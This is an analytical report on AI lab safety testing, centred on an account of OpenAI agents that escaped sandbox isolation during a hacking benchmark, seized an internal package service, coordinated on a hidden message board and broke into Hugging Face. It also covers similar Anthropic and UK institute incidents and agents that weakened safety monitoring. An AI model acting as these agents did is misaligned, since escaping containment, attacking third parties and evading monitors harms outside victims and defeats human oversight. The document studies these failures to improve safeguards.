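Safety tests can also be expensive to build, apart from the computing power they use. A company asked Chris Canal's firm, EquiStamp, to build a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished security flaws. Canal said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. He would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for these flaws.

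### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's launches

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI over a lack of care, made a broader criticism than the testers did. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He accepted that the company had "thrived by trial and error", but argued that the approach makes failures inevitable and that the stakes grow as models become more capable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

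He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, so he would probably have met such specialists if they had played much part in them, though one employee can't know everyone's background.

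Whether Robinson was right has little to do with the money he had presumably made from OpenAI before he criticised it, though some readers dismissed his essay for that reason. More seriously, the essay is weak evidence about which checks suffered, because he was criticising the culture and not particular tests. He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

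OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company had also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed its own safety tests. In November, OpenAI added that it now required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, and that its new requirements slowed releases. A company that cared only about launching would not have shelved the model. But OpenAI did so after a summer of serious incidents, so the decision is weaker evidence about the years Robinson was describing.

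### When iterative deployment works

The best argument for iterative deployment is that customers find faults no testing team would. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a model (an invented figure), a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations will appear about ten times a day. A test of one million simulated conversations would probably have missed it.

Releases also help people prepare. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at using them in real attacks, so wide access should help defenders, at least until models become better at attacking. This is a good reason to give access to defenders, but not necessarily to everyone else. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to approved partners. One of them, Mozilla, used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants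 a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how the approach can work after a wide release. Soon after the model's release on 9 June 2026, Amazon found a jailbreak that the tests had missed, which let it use the model to search for security flaws. On 12 June, the US government barred foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone because it could not tell which users were citizens. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic then worked with the government on a system to block such jailbreaks and restored access on 1 July. However, the government forced the withdrawal, while Anthropic thought the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models did.

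All of this depends on the first failures being small enough to survive. Suppose the fault that appears ten times a day goes unfixed for three days, so it occurs 30 times. If each occurrence costs someone $1,000, the total is $30,000, and months of extra testing would be a waste. But if one occurrence in a thousand causes a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $300 million (30 × 0.001 × $10 billion). Some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, can't be undone. Although a company can switch off Fable 5, it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded.

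The company also has to notice the failure. Users will complain about wrong answers, but a criminal who gets useful help won't report it, and a model that conceals its misbehaviour may leave little evidence.

A careful release also doesn't protect anyone from damage a model does before it is released. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable model with the wrong aims could already cause harm then or in the lab's own tests. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a lab's own test.

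A staged release keeps some of the benefits at lower risk. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners, down from 90. If a hidden ability takes a team 60 days to find on average, as in the earlier example, cutting access from 90 days to 30 would lower the chance of finding it from 78% to 39%. More testers could make up some of the difference.

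### Telling faster testing from thinner testing

A lab could check whether shorter testing has reduced its protection by planting 20 faults in a copy of a model, then giving one team eight weeks to find them and another team one week. If the first team found 16 and the second 15, the lab would have lost little by shortening the test. If the second team found only six, the shorter test would be less thorough, no matter how many automated attempts it included. The lab should plant faults that take some investigation to understand, because a week may be enough to find the obvious ones.

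It could also keep records during ordinary testing:

| What to measure | Sign of faster testing | Sign of thinner testing |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours spent on each danger | About the same, in fewer days | Fewer |
| New faults found each day | Almost none by the end | Still arriving when testing stops |
| Strange results | Explained before release | Still unexplained at release |
| Tests repeated on the final version | Enough to detect important changes | Few or none |
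| Predictions compared with real use | As accurate as before | Less accurate |

A count of new faults is easy to keep but also easy to misread. A team that finds 12 faults in its first week, then five, then one, may have found most of what its methods can find, or it may be tired or need a different method. Expert hours, by contrast, measure effort but not what it achieved.

Comparing predictions with real use comes closest to measuring whether the tests worked, at least for common faults. The lab must keep its methods stable enough for the comparison to be fair. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check its predictions for that model, and said it would prioritize such checks in future.

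## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and safeguards left off internal tests

Testing a model before release can itself cause harm. To find out how well a model can hack, a lab has to let it try. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models went outside the test they were taking and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to turn a particular weakness in a program into a working attack. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, but many had tasks that were probably impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold something useful.

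Staff had seen signs of trouble several times before the break-in. This timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Continued training and testing |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network during ExploitGym | Investigated, then let the test continue |
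| 4–5 July | A crashed software service that agents had taken over | Shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No known way back in for the agents | Restarted its hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Stopped the test, then told Hugging Face and the public |

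### Why OpenAI switched its safeguards off

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to measure its models' full capability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks and a classifier blocks 95% of its attempts. With the classifier on, the model would score 3%, and the lab might conclude that the model was bad at hacking. But a criminal who stole the weights or found a good jailbreak would have a model that could solve 60% of the tasks.

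This is a good reason to switch off a classifier that blocks hacking. But the test also lacked several other safeguards, and the same reason doesn't apply equally to all of them.

| Missing safeguard | What it does | Would it have distorted the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Block dangerous hacking requests | Yes |
| Production instructions | Tell the model to stay within bounds | Possibly |
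| Automatic review | Checks risky actions before they happen | Possibly, if it blocked legitimate attempts |
| Reasoning monitors | Alert staff to suspicious reasoning or actions | No, unless staff stopped the run |

The need to measure full ability explains why nothing blocked the agents, but OpenAI gave a different reason for the missing reasoning monitors. It wrote that it had historically concentrated them on internal coding and less on research.

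OpenAI expected isolation to contain the risk instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access and got software packages from the internal service that could reach the internet. The company had tested this arrangement and believed it balanced security and usefulness, given the threat as understood at the time.

The plan had a foreseeable weakness. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws, while relying on the models not to find an unknown flaw in the software that connected them to the outside. The designers couldn't know how likely the models were to find one, because they didn't yet know how good the models were. A test of unknown ability needs containment that would hold even if the model did very well.

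### The employees who warned executives

Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security procedures.

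The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but it relied on the unnamed employees for what happened afterwards. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it was still changing its security practices as models improved, but recognized "a need to move faster". None of the replies the newspaper printed confirms or denies the exchange with executives.

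If the account is accurate, two people had pointed out the missing safeguard before its absence mattered. The executives may have received many other warnings that came to nothing, and the story doesn't establish that these emails were about ExploitGym. But the executives reportedly replied about the schedule without giving any reason to think the risk was low. That comes close to cutting a corner, though they declined to add a protection rather than removing one.

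Outside researchers described a similar reception. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Pusateri said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported.

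### What staff noticed in May and June

OpenAI had intended many of the agents it was training in May to work without internet access or contact with one another. The team that saw agents reaching the internet and an agent using a message board had therefore seen both restrictions fail.

The team had evidence that isolation, the main protection in OpenAI's hacking tests, didn't work. That was reason enough to find out how the agents had got through before running another such test, even though nobody could have predicted from it that agents would attack Hugging Face six weeks later. It isn't clear whom the team told. OpenAI has acknowledged that weaknesses in how it responded to and passed on early warnings contributed to the incident.

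In a more alarming event on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. This shouldn't count against the staff, because nothing suggests that anyone noticed it at the time, even though it looks like an obvious warning now. OpenAI described it after a long investigation and has found no evidence connecting it to the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed.

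On 27 June, staff had much more information. After the alert about network scanning, they traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't have to stop. The responders had found this warning sign and understood where it came from, although Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several such signs.

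The on-call staff's decision was partly defensible. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and scanning a network is an ordinary way to begin. OpenAI also lacked clear rules about who could stop a run. One of the outside investigators who later studied the break-in called it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence, so it would be unfair to expect the staff to have foreseen it.

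Even without foreseeing it, they had seen enough danger by then to justify pausing the run while somebody found out what else the agents had done. Each agent was supposed to work separately on attacking an assigned program, but the responders had found the agents cooperating and exploring OpenAI's own network. It was at least the second time in about a month that staff had seen agents get around their isolation.

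Agents had in fact done something worse the day before the alert, when they gained administrator control of the package service, which they kept until 5 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained this control, in which the agent discovers that others were using a bulletin board to help one another. Someone who read that transcript on 27 June would have learned about both problems, but would have needed to know which of many transcripts to open.

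### The outage and the restart

OpenAI discovered the takeover because the agents overloaded the service and it crashed. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised user account and unauthorised software that could run commands. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had found to administrator access, and built a new copy of the service. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the service's software.

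Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the board, or didn't realise how important the agents' cooperation was, even though one team had seen the board in May and the responders had found it again on 27 June.

This is closer to Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy than anything Barkett and colleagues found at an AI lab, because it involves a specific warning and specific decisions. The record is still incomplete, though. Someone may have reported the board to a manager who thought it unimportant, or the on-call staff may never have mentioned it. Only in the second case would the company's structure clearly have kept a problem from reaching its leaders.

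OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, two days after it opened the investigation. It had fixed the flaw it knew about and probably thought this had solved the security problem. *What Happened*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that OpenAI kept training the models that had learned to use the message board. The models still depended on a shared package service, and OpenAI still wasn't monitoring their reasoning during the tests.

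Wijk and colleagues report that in the restart OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The earliest runs in their data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's log shows agents on the public internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

This was the hardest of the decisions to defend. The models had found the first flaw, so fixing it gave little reason to think they wouldn't find another. The leaders didn't know about the message board, but that only partly excuses them, because they did know that agents had taken control of a service meant to help contain them.

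A small trial would have delayed the full test by only a day or so. Suppose that one agent in 50 would have got around its isolation within a day. If OpenAI had run 100 agents for a day first, it would have had about an 87% chance of seeing at least one do so (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The real rate might have been lower, and the trial would have been useless unless someone checked what the agents had done.

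### Detection and disclosure

Agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and spread through several of its systems over the next two days. About 1,200 agents used the new message board, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. Many of the agents, including the main organisers, suddenly stopped running early on 12 July. The investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. OpenAI hadn't yet detected the attack, so the runs probably weren't ended in response to it.

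Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe. OpenAI had some reason to suspect its own models, since it had discovered less than two weeks earlier that its agents had taken over an internal service. This was fairly weak evidence, though, because other people's models could also have carried out the break-in.

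OpenAI found the connection almost by accident, while investigating a 19 July alert about a separate attack by agents on its own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face on 20 July. The public announcement followed a day later. OpenAI took nine days from the first breach to understand the incident, but then disclosed it quickly.

Hugging Face's defences had a similar weakness. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its software had connected the early signs of an attack but failed to rate them as serious enough to alert the on-call team.

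### What OpenAI says would have caught it

OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post on 26 August. It wrote in the report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the post that they "should have". The post's wording comes close to admitting a mistake rather than just a missed opportunity, and the evidence from 27 June and 7 July supports it.

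OpenAI also said that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often openly described their actions in their reasoning. One described the group as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token".

But OpenAI was testing its monitoring on an incident it had already studied. For its review of past records, it had used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the current system benefited from the same work, its success on this incident is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. OpenAI accepts that future incidents may look different.

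An alert also helps only if people act on it. Staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and decided to let the test continue. The new rule requiring them to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes may matter as much as the monitor. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to stop the run if the system had classed it as a serious breach.

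OpenAI's experiments with its other missing safeguards, which it called preliminary, were encouraging too. When it repeated ExploitGym tasks with its production instructions and software, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have attacked it. Seven might have achieved much less, because the agents depended heavily on one another's discoveries, but one successful agent could still have done damage.

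### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis.

Their report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it covers few of the decisions OpenAI's staff made. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May and the response after the break-in. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the assignment as covering only that final week. The agreed questions also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI conducted its own investigation.

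The two accounts mostly agree where they overlap. Wijk and colleagues confirm that OpenAI had intentionally switched off the classifiers for hacking. They also report the size of the restart and provide the transcript showing that evidence of the message board existed on 26 June. They can't confirm that the new monitoring would have caught the agents, or explain why on-call staff let the test continue, because their work didn't cover either question.

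At OpenAI's request, they also examined how the test itself encouraged misbehaviour. They cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Giving an agent an impossible task, a large computing budget and no approved way to give up was therefore another decision that increased the risk. This danger was harder to foresee than a failed sandbox, since staff couldn't easily tell an impossible task from one that was too hard for earlier models.

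The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although it was one of the models in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their broad findings are probably sound, because they checked samples by hand and the message board survived. But they warned that the model's summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

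### Was this normalization of deviance?

OpenAI let work continue after agents got around their isolation in May and again in June, then restarted it after a partial fix in July. This looks a lot like NASA's repeated decisions to fly with damaged seals. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who study crime and security at Georgetown University, compared the incident with theories of how organisations come to break rules and concluded that normalization of deviance "remains a hypothesis". One episode can't show that a company repeatedly accepted a risk, and the public record of OpenAI's decisions is too short to test the idea.

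Their caution is justified. Normalization requires people to get used to a departure, and the leaders who handled the July outage can't have got used to a message board they didn't know about. Different people also seem to have made the three decisions. The best evidence for normalization would be a record showing that the on-call staff let the June test continue because they had seen such behaviour before without bad consequences, but nobody has published one.

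A simpler explanation that fits at least as well is that the models became more capable while the exemption from production safeguards stayed in place. A sandbox and a package service might have been adequate protection for a hacking test with a weaker model. That protection could become inadequate without anyone relaxing a rule, so there was no proposed change to review. The same thing happened at the invented lab that kept reading 500 logs while its model's misbehaviour became rarer and more harmful.

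Lemieux and Abouzeid find more support for the idea of an incubation period, in which warnings build up before a disaster without anyone recognising what they mean. About seven weeks passed between the first message on the board and the outage. The idea of an incubation period describes this sequence well, but it does not show whether staff were careless, overworked or unaware of one another's findings.

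### How common is the exemption?

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems while taking hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses in its products. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

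Anthropic at first blamed the test set-up more than the models' alignment, partly because the models' written reasoning described the tests as simulations. In September, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased toward interpretations of the evidence that let the models continue. Its first search had also missed one of the four incidents. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic hasn't described any earlier sightings that staff could have acted on, so the danger may have been less visible there.

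The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also ran hacking tests in July with the developers' classifiers off and internet access deliberately left on. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), agents did things the testers had not approved, such as inventing identities to try to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code, which the programmer refused to do.

All three organisations had the same good reason for switching off the classifiers, but they relied on different protections to prevent harm. OpenAI's isolation had flaws that its models could exploit. Anthropic's partner had not isolated the models properly, and the British institute didn't isolate them from the internet at all. In each case, the remaining protection was too weak for models working without their usual safeguards.

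News reports have suggested that the exemption is common across the industry. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) wrote that labs often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. Gioino attributes this to Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, and mentions a paper they had just published with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

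Chan made the claim about safeguards at a briefing for reporters in Washington on 29 September, not in the paper, which came out the day before and is about the future risk that AI could speed up its own development. He said that running with "cyber safeguards off" was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name one. The claim, including the word "often", therefore rests on the judgement of informed researchers rather than on a survey.

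OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that research work such as training and testing "often" lacks the production safeguards it uses for customers. This establishes a general practice at one large lab, which makes it better evidence than Anthropic's disclosures, which cover only certain tests. Neither company has published what share of its internal work lacks these safeguards.

Counts of incidents don't measure how much the exemption adds to the risk either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. Some of these may have happened with every safeguard on, and many tests without safeguards presumably ended without trouble and never became public. To measure the added risk, a lab would have to run the same tests with and without each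 safeguard, in an environment where a failure could do no harm.

Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend "safeguard parity" between products and tests. Taken literally, this would require labs to leave their classifiers on during tests, so they couldn't learn what a model can do without them. The rule works much better for monitoring, because monitors that only alert staff would use computing power but wouldn't change the scores. A test in which OpenAI asks a model to attack software also needs monitoring at least as much as an ordinary customer's conversation does.

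## How organisations keep safeguards from eroding

A safeguard can become too weak without anyone loosening a rule, as probably happened with OpenAI's hacking tests. Chemical engineers handle problems like this with a method called management of change, which forbids anyone to modify a plant, or the way staff run it, until someone has reviewed the hazards and recorded the result.

### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

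Few companies worked this way in 1974. On 27 March that year, staff at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in eastern England, found a crack in one of six linked reactors. The reactors held hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid that the company used to make an ingredient of nylon. Managers met the next day and decided to remove the cracked reactor and join its neighbours with a pipe so production could continue. Only the plant engineer worried about restarting before they knew what had caused the crack.

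The reactors had 28-inch openings, but the plant had no pipe that size, so it used 20-inch pipe for the bypass. Each reactor stood a little lower than the one before, so the pipe needed a kink. Fitters attached it with flexible bellows and rested it on scaffolding. According to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, nobody did calculations for the kinked section or the bellows, or drew up the design. Staff checked the bypass for leaks at about the plant's working pressure, but did not test it at the higher pressure the British standard called for.

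The bypass held for two months. On 1 June it burst while staff were restarting the plant, and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room. (The official inquiry blamed the bypass. Some experts have argued that a smaller pipe nearby failed first.)

The crack came from an earlier change. According to Mundy in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, staff had dealt with a small leak by spraying the reactor with cooling water, and nitrates in the water cracked the steel. Mundy isn't sure a review would have caught this, because it would have needed both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew about corrosion. The plant also had no senior mechanical engineer when managers approved the pipe, because the works engineer's post had been vacant since January.

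### What American law requires

The United States made management of change compulsory for many dangerous processes in 1992, with OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). OSHA is the federal workplace safety regulator. Before a company changes the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must address five points:

1. the technical basis for the change
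2. its effect on safety and health
3. any changes to operating procedures
4. how long the change needs to last
5. who has to authorise it

The company must then train the affected workers before the process restarts, and update its documents. OSHA exempts only "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one.

An AI lab would have to be careful with that exemption, because how well a sandbox works depends on what the model inside it can do, just as a tank's safety depends on what it holds. A lab could mistake running a new model in an old sandbox for a replacement in kind, since nobody edits the sandbox. If OpenAI had treated each more capable model as a change to its hacking tests, someone would have had to ask beforehand whether the package service could still contain it. They might have given the wrong answer, but they would have had to write down their reasons.

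Staffing can count as a change too. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when reorganisations, staff changes and budget revisions need a review. At a lab, such a review might cover moving the people who answer monitoring alerts into a product team.

The American rule has two gaps that can let safeguards erode slowly. A company has to assess each proposed change, but it doesn't have to compare the result with the original design. Alaska Airlines could have addressed all of the rule's five points each time it lengthened the interval between greasings. The rule also lets the company choose who authorises a change, and that can be the manager who wants the change.

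Most of the evidence for management of change comes from accidents at plants that didn't use it properly, so it has the same weakness as the research on drift. The case for the method rests more on the reasonable idea that people find more faults in a design when they have to look for them.

### A change record for one access rule

The hypothetical lab from the beginning of this account required a second person to approve every request to open model weights. A year ago it began letting approvers answer from their phones. Now the infrastructure team wants an automated check to replace the second person for read-only requests at night. The lab might record the proposal like this (all the figures are invented):

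| Entry | What the lab writes down |
|---|---|
| Reason | Six urgent repairs a week wait an average of three hours for an approver |
| Evidence about the risk | Testers posing as thieves sent 50 requests from staff accounts. Night approvers stopped 40, and the automated check stopped 36 |
| Comparison with the original rule | When approvers had to be in the office, they stopped 45 of 50 |
| Substitute safeguard | Engineers view the weights on a locked-down machine. Of the 14 testers who passed the check, two managed to copy any weights |
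| Approver | A security manager who doesn't report to the infrastructure team or share its deadlines |
| Expiry date | 90 days from approval, after which the old rule returns |
| Trigger for reversal | Anyone copies weights in a test, or nobody reviews a night session by noon the next day |

The first entry covers the burden of the old rule, and the second covers the risk of the new one. Keeping them separate makes it harder to pass off an argument about burden as one about risk. The five questions for judging a change in advance were meant to serve the same purpose.

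The check keeps 90% of the protection of last week's rule (36 ÷ 40) and 80% of the original's (36 ÷ 45), and it lets in 14 thieves instead of the original's five. An approver who saw only those figures should probably refuse. But on the locked-down machine, only two of the 50 testers could copy weights, whereas all five who got past the original rule presumably could have. The new arrangement may therefore protect better against theft than the original did, although more intruders could look at the weights.

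The trial is too small to settle this, because the difference between two successes in 50 attempts and five in 50 could easily be due to chance. An automated check takes little effort to test, so the approver could allow the change for 90 days and ask for several thousand more attempts before any renewal.

The approver should also ask what else the team considered. Mundy describes the common mistake of settling on a solution before studying the problem and the alternatives. With only six urgent requests a week, the lab could pay someone to stay awake and approve them, which might cost less than building and maintaining the check.

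The expiry date is there because temporary arrangements tend to last. AIChE's *Manage Temporary Changes* (2012), a safety bulletin for chemical engineers, describes a plant where staff wanted to install a pressure transmitter quickly. They connected it with tubing that didn't meet engineering standards, and skipped the review because the fitting was temporary. About three years later the tubing burst, and the fire destroyed the plant.

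Mundy recommends that managers track how many temporary changes are in place and how many are past their due date. A lab can go further by having software withdraw a permission automatically on its due date, whereas a temporary pipe stays until somebody removes it. People who want to keep the change then have to make the case again. The lab should require this for every renewal too, or the approver may end up extending the permission every 90 days without reading anything.

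The lab should choose the trigger for reversal before the change takes effect, when nobody is used to the new arrangement yet. Someone outside the project should make the decision to reverse. Otherwise the project's manager can waive the trigger, as Lawrence Mulloy did with NASA's launch constraint.

### Who may change a safeguard

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Requiring a change record does not stop an agent that can edit the monitor's settings without filing one.

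A lab can protect its safeguards by separating the power to propose a change from the power to make it. An agent that finds a monitor is slowing its work could propose a change, but its credentials shouldn't let it alter the monitor. The monitoring system could require digital signatures from two named people who don't work on the project before accepting new settings. This also protects the lab when a hurried engineer gives an agent a vague instruction such as "fix whatever is blocking the run".

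Requiring a signature only helps if the signer reads the proposal. If agents send 100 proposals a day, the signers may start approving them as automatically as Claude Code's users approved its prompts. The lab could cap the number of proposals, or require an employee to sponsor each one.

### Does this add too much delay?

Mundy accepts the objection that all of this adds work to an organisation that may already have too many procedures. A slow review can delay safety improvements, and people who lose patience with it may try to bypass it. A badly designed change process would therefore encourage the unrecorded workarounds it was meant to prevent.

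Only a few changes need heavy review. A lab might make 400 changes to its safeguards in a year. If 340 are true replacements in kind that take five minutes each to log, 50 need two hours of review, and ten need 40 hours, the total is about 530 hours, or a little over a quarter of one person's working year. The ten big reviews could each delay a project by a week or more, but these are the changes most worth delaying. Mundy similarly wants the approver's seniority to depend on how much risk remains.

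In urgent cases, some chemical plants let a qualified person on shift approve a change, which others then review fully at the first opportunity. Similarly, a security specialist on call could check the night engineer's reason and the risk, then allow access for four hours. The full review would follow in the morning. This works only if someone competent is always available.

Organisations need to review changes that tighten a safeguard as well as those that loosen one, because a change meant to improve safety can reduce it. NASA raised the pressure in its leak tests to make the shuttle safer, and the tests then damaged the putty that protected the seals. A lab could let staff tighten a safeguard immediately through the urgent route and review the change within a few days.

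### The power to stop work

Reviewing a change beforehand can't catch every problem, so someone also has to be able to stop work that is going wrong. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff have the authority to delay or halt a release, and that managers under pressure to ship be unable to overrule them.

The evidence comes from case histories, not experiments, and suggests that formal authority has little effect without independence. After the Challenger reforms, for example, NASA's safety staff still got their funding from the projects they checked. At OpenAI, the staff who handled the 27 June alert didn't have clear rules about who could stop a test.

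Even someone with clear authority to stop a test may be reluctant to use it, because most stops will prove unnecessary. If stopping a test costs $1 million and a serious incident would cost $100 million, a stop that would prevent the incident is worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident is above 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 stops will interrupt harmless work. Colleagues who judge decisions by their outcomes will think the person overcautious. The lab has to say in advance that it expects false alarms, and it should be suspicious if there are none.

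The power to restart a test matters as much as the power to stop it, as OpenAI's quick return to hacking tests in July showed. A lab could let anyone on call stop a test for 24 hours, but require someone outside the project to approve the restart. That person would want to know whether the staff had explained the whole incident or only fixed the part they noticed.

### Answering objections in writing

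Barkett and colleagues also want labs to record safety objections, answer them in writing and send them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure. In the disasters they studied, managers followed procedure when they overruled concerns that people had raised through the proper channels.

Written objections can help protect safeguards, but they don't guarantee a change. Leon Ray objected in writing to the shuttle's joints in 1977, and NASA kept the design. A written answer is more useful if it has to address the risk. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered two worried employees by pointing to the release schedule. That reply would have been clearly incomplete under a rule that every answer must say why the risk is acceptable and what evidence would change the writer's mind.

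Written answers also help people judge a decision fairly later, since nobody has to rely on memories that the outcome has altered. But managers may become more cautious about what they put on paper, and a lawyer might advise them to write as little as possible.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes part of this compulsory. Large developers must give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must tell whoever made a report each month what it is doing about it, and share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers at least every quarter. The law doesn't require those responses to be adequate.

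### Imagining the failure first

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down how it happened. Barkett and colleagues recommend holding one before a release. The exercise lets people voice doubts that might otherwise sound disloyal, and it makes them say how much risk they are accepting.

Premortems seem to reduce overconfidence. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), students assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who used other methods, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. But lower confidence isn't always more accurate, and the experiment did not test whether premortems prevent failures.

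In a premortem for OpenAI's hacking test, the team might well have suggested that the agents would find a flaw in the package service, but it probably wouldn't have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. Premortems are best at revealing dangers that someone on the team already half suspects.

### Reporting without blame

Barkett and colleagues' model for incident reporting is aviation, where pilots and others can report safety problems anonymously and without fear of punishment. The people who caused a problem often know the most about it, so a company that punishes them will learn less.

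A lab can't easily tell from the number of reports whether such a system is working. For example, a lab might have 200 near misses a year and hear about 10% of them, or 20. It then stops punishing people who report, and the share rises to 40%. If the number of near misses also halves to 100, the lab will receive 40 reports, twice as many as before, even though it has become safer. The lab can get a better idea by comparing the reports with problems that its automatic monitors found independently.

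No-fault reporting also needs limits. A lab that promised never to punish anyone for anything they reported could not punish an employee who deliberately switched off a monitor and then reported it. Dekker's objection still applies, because people don't report what has come to seem normal.

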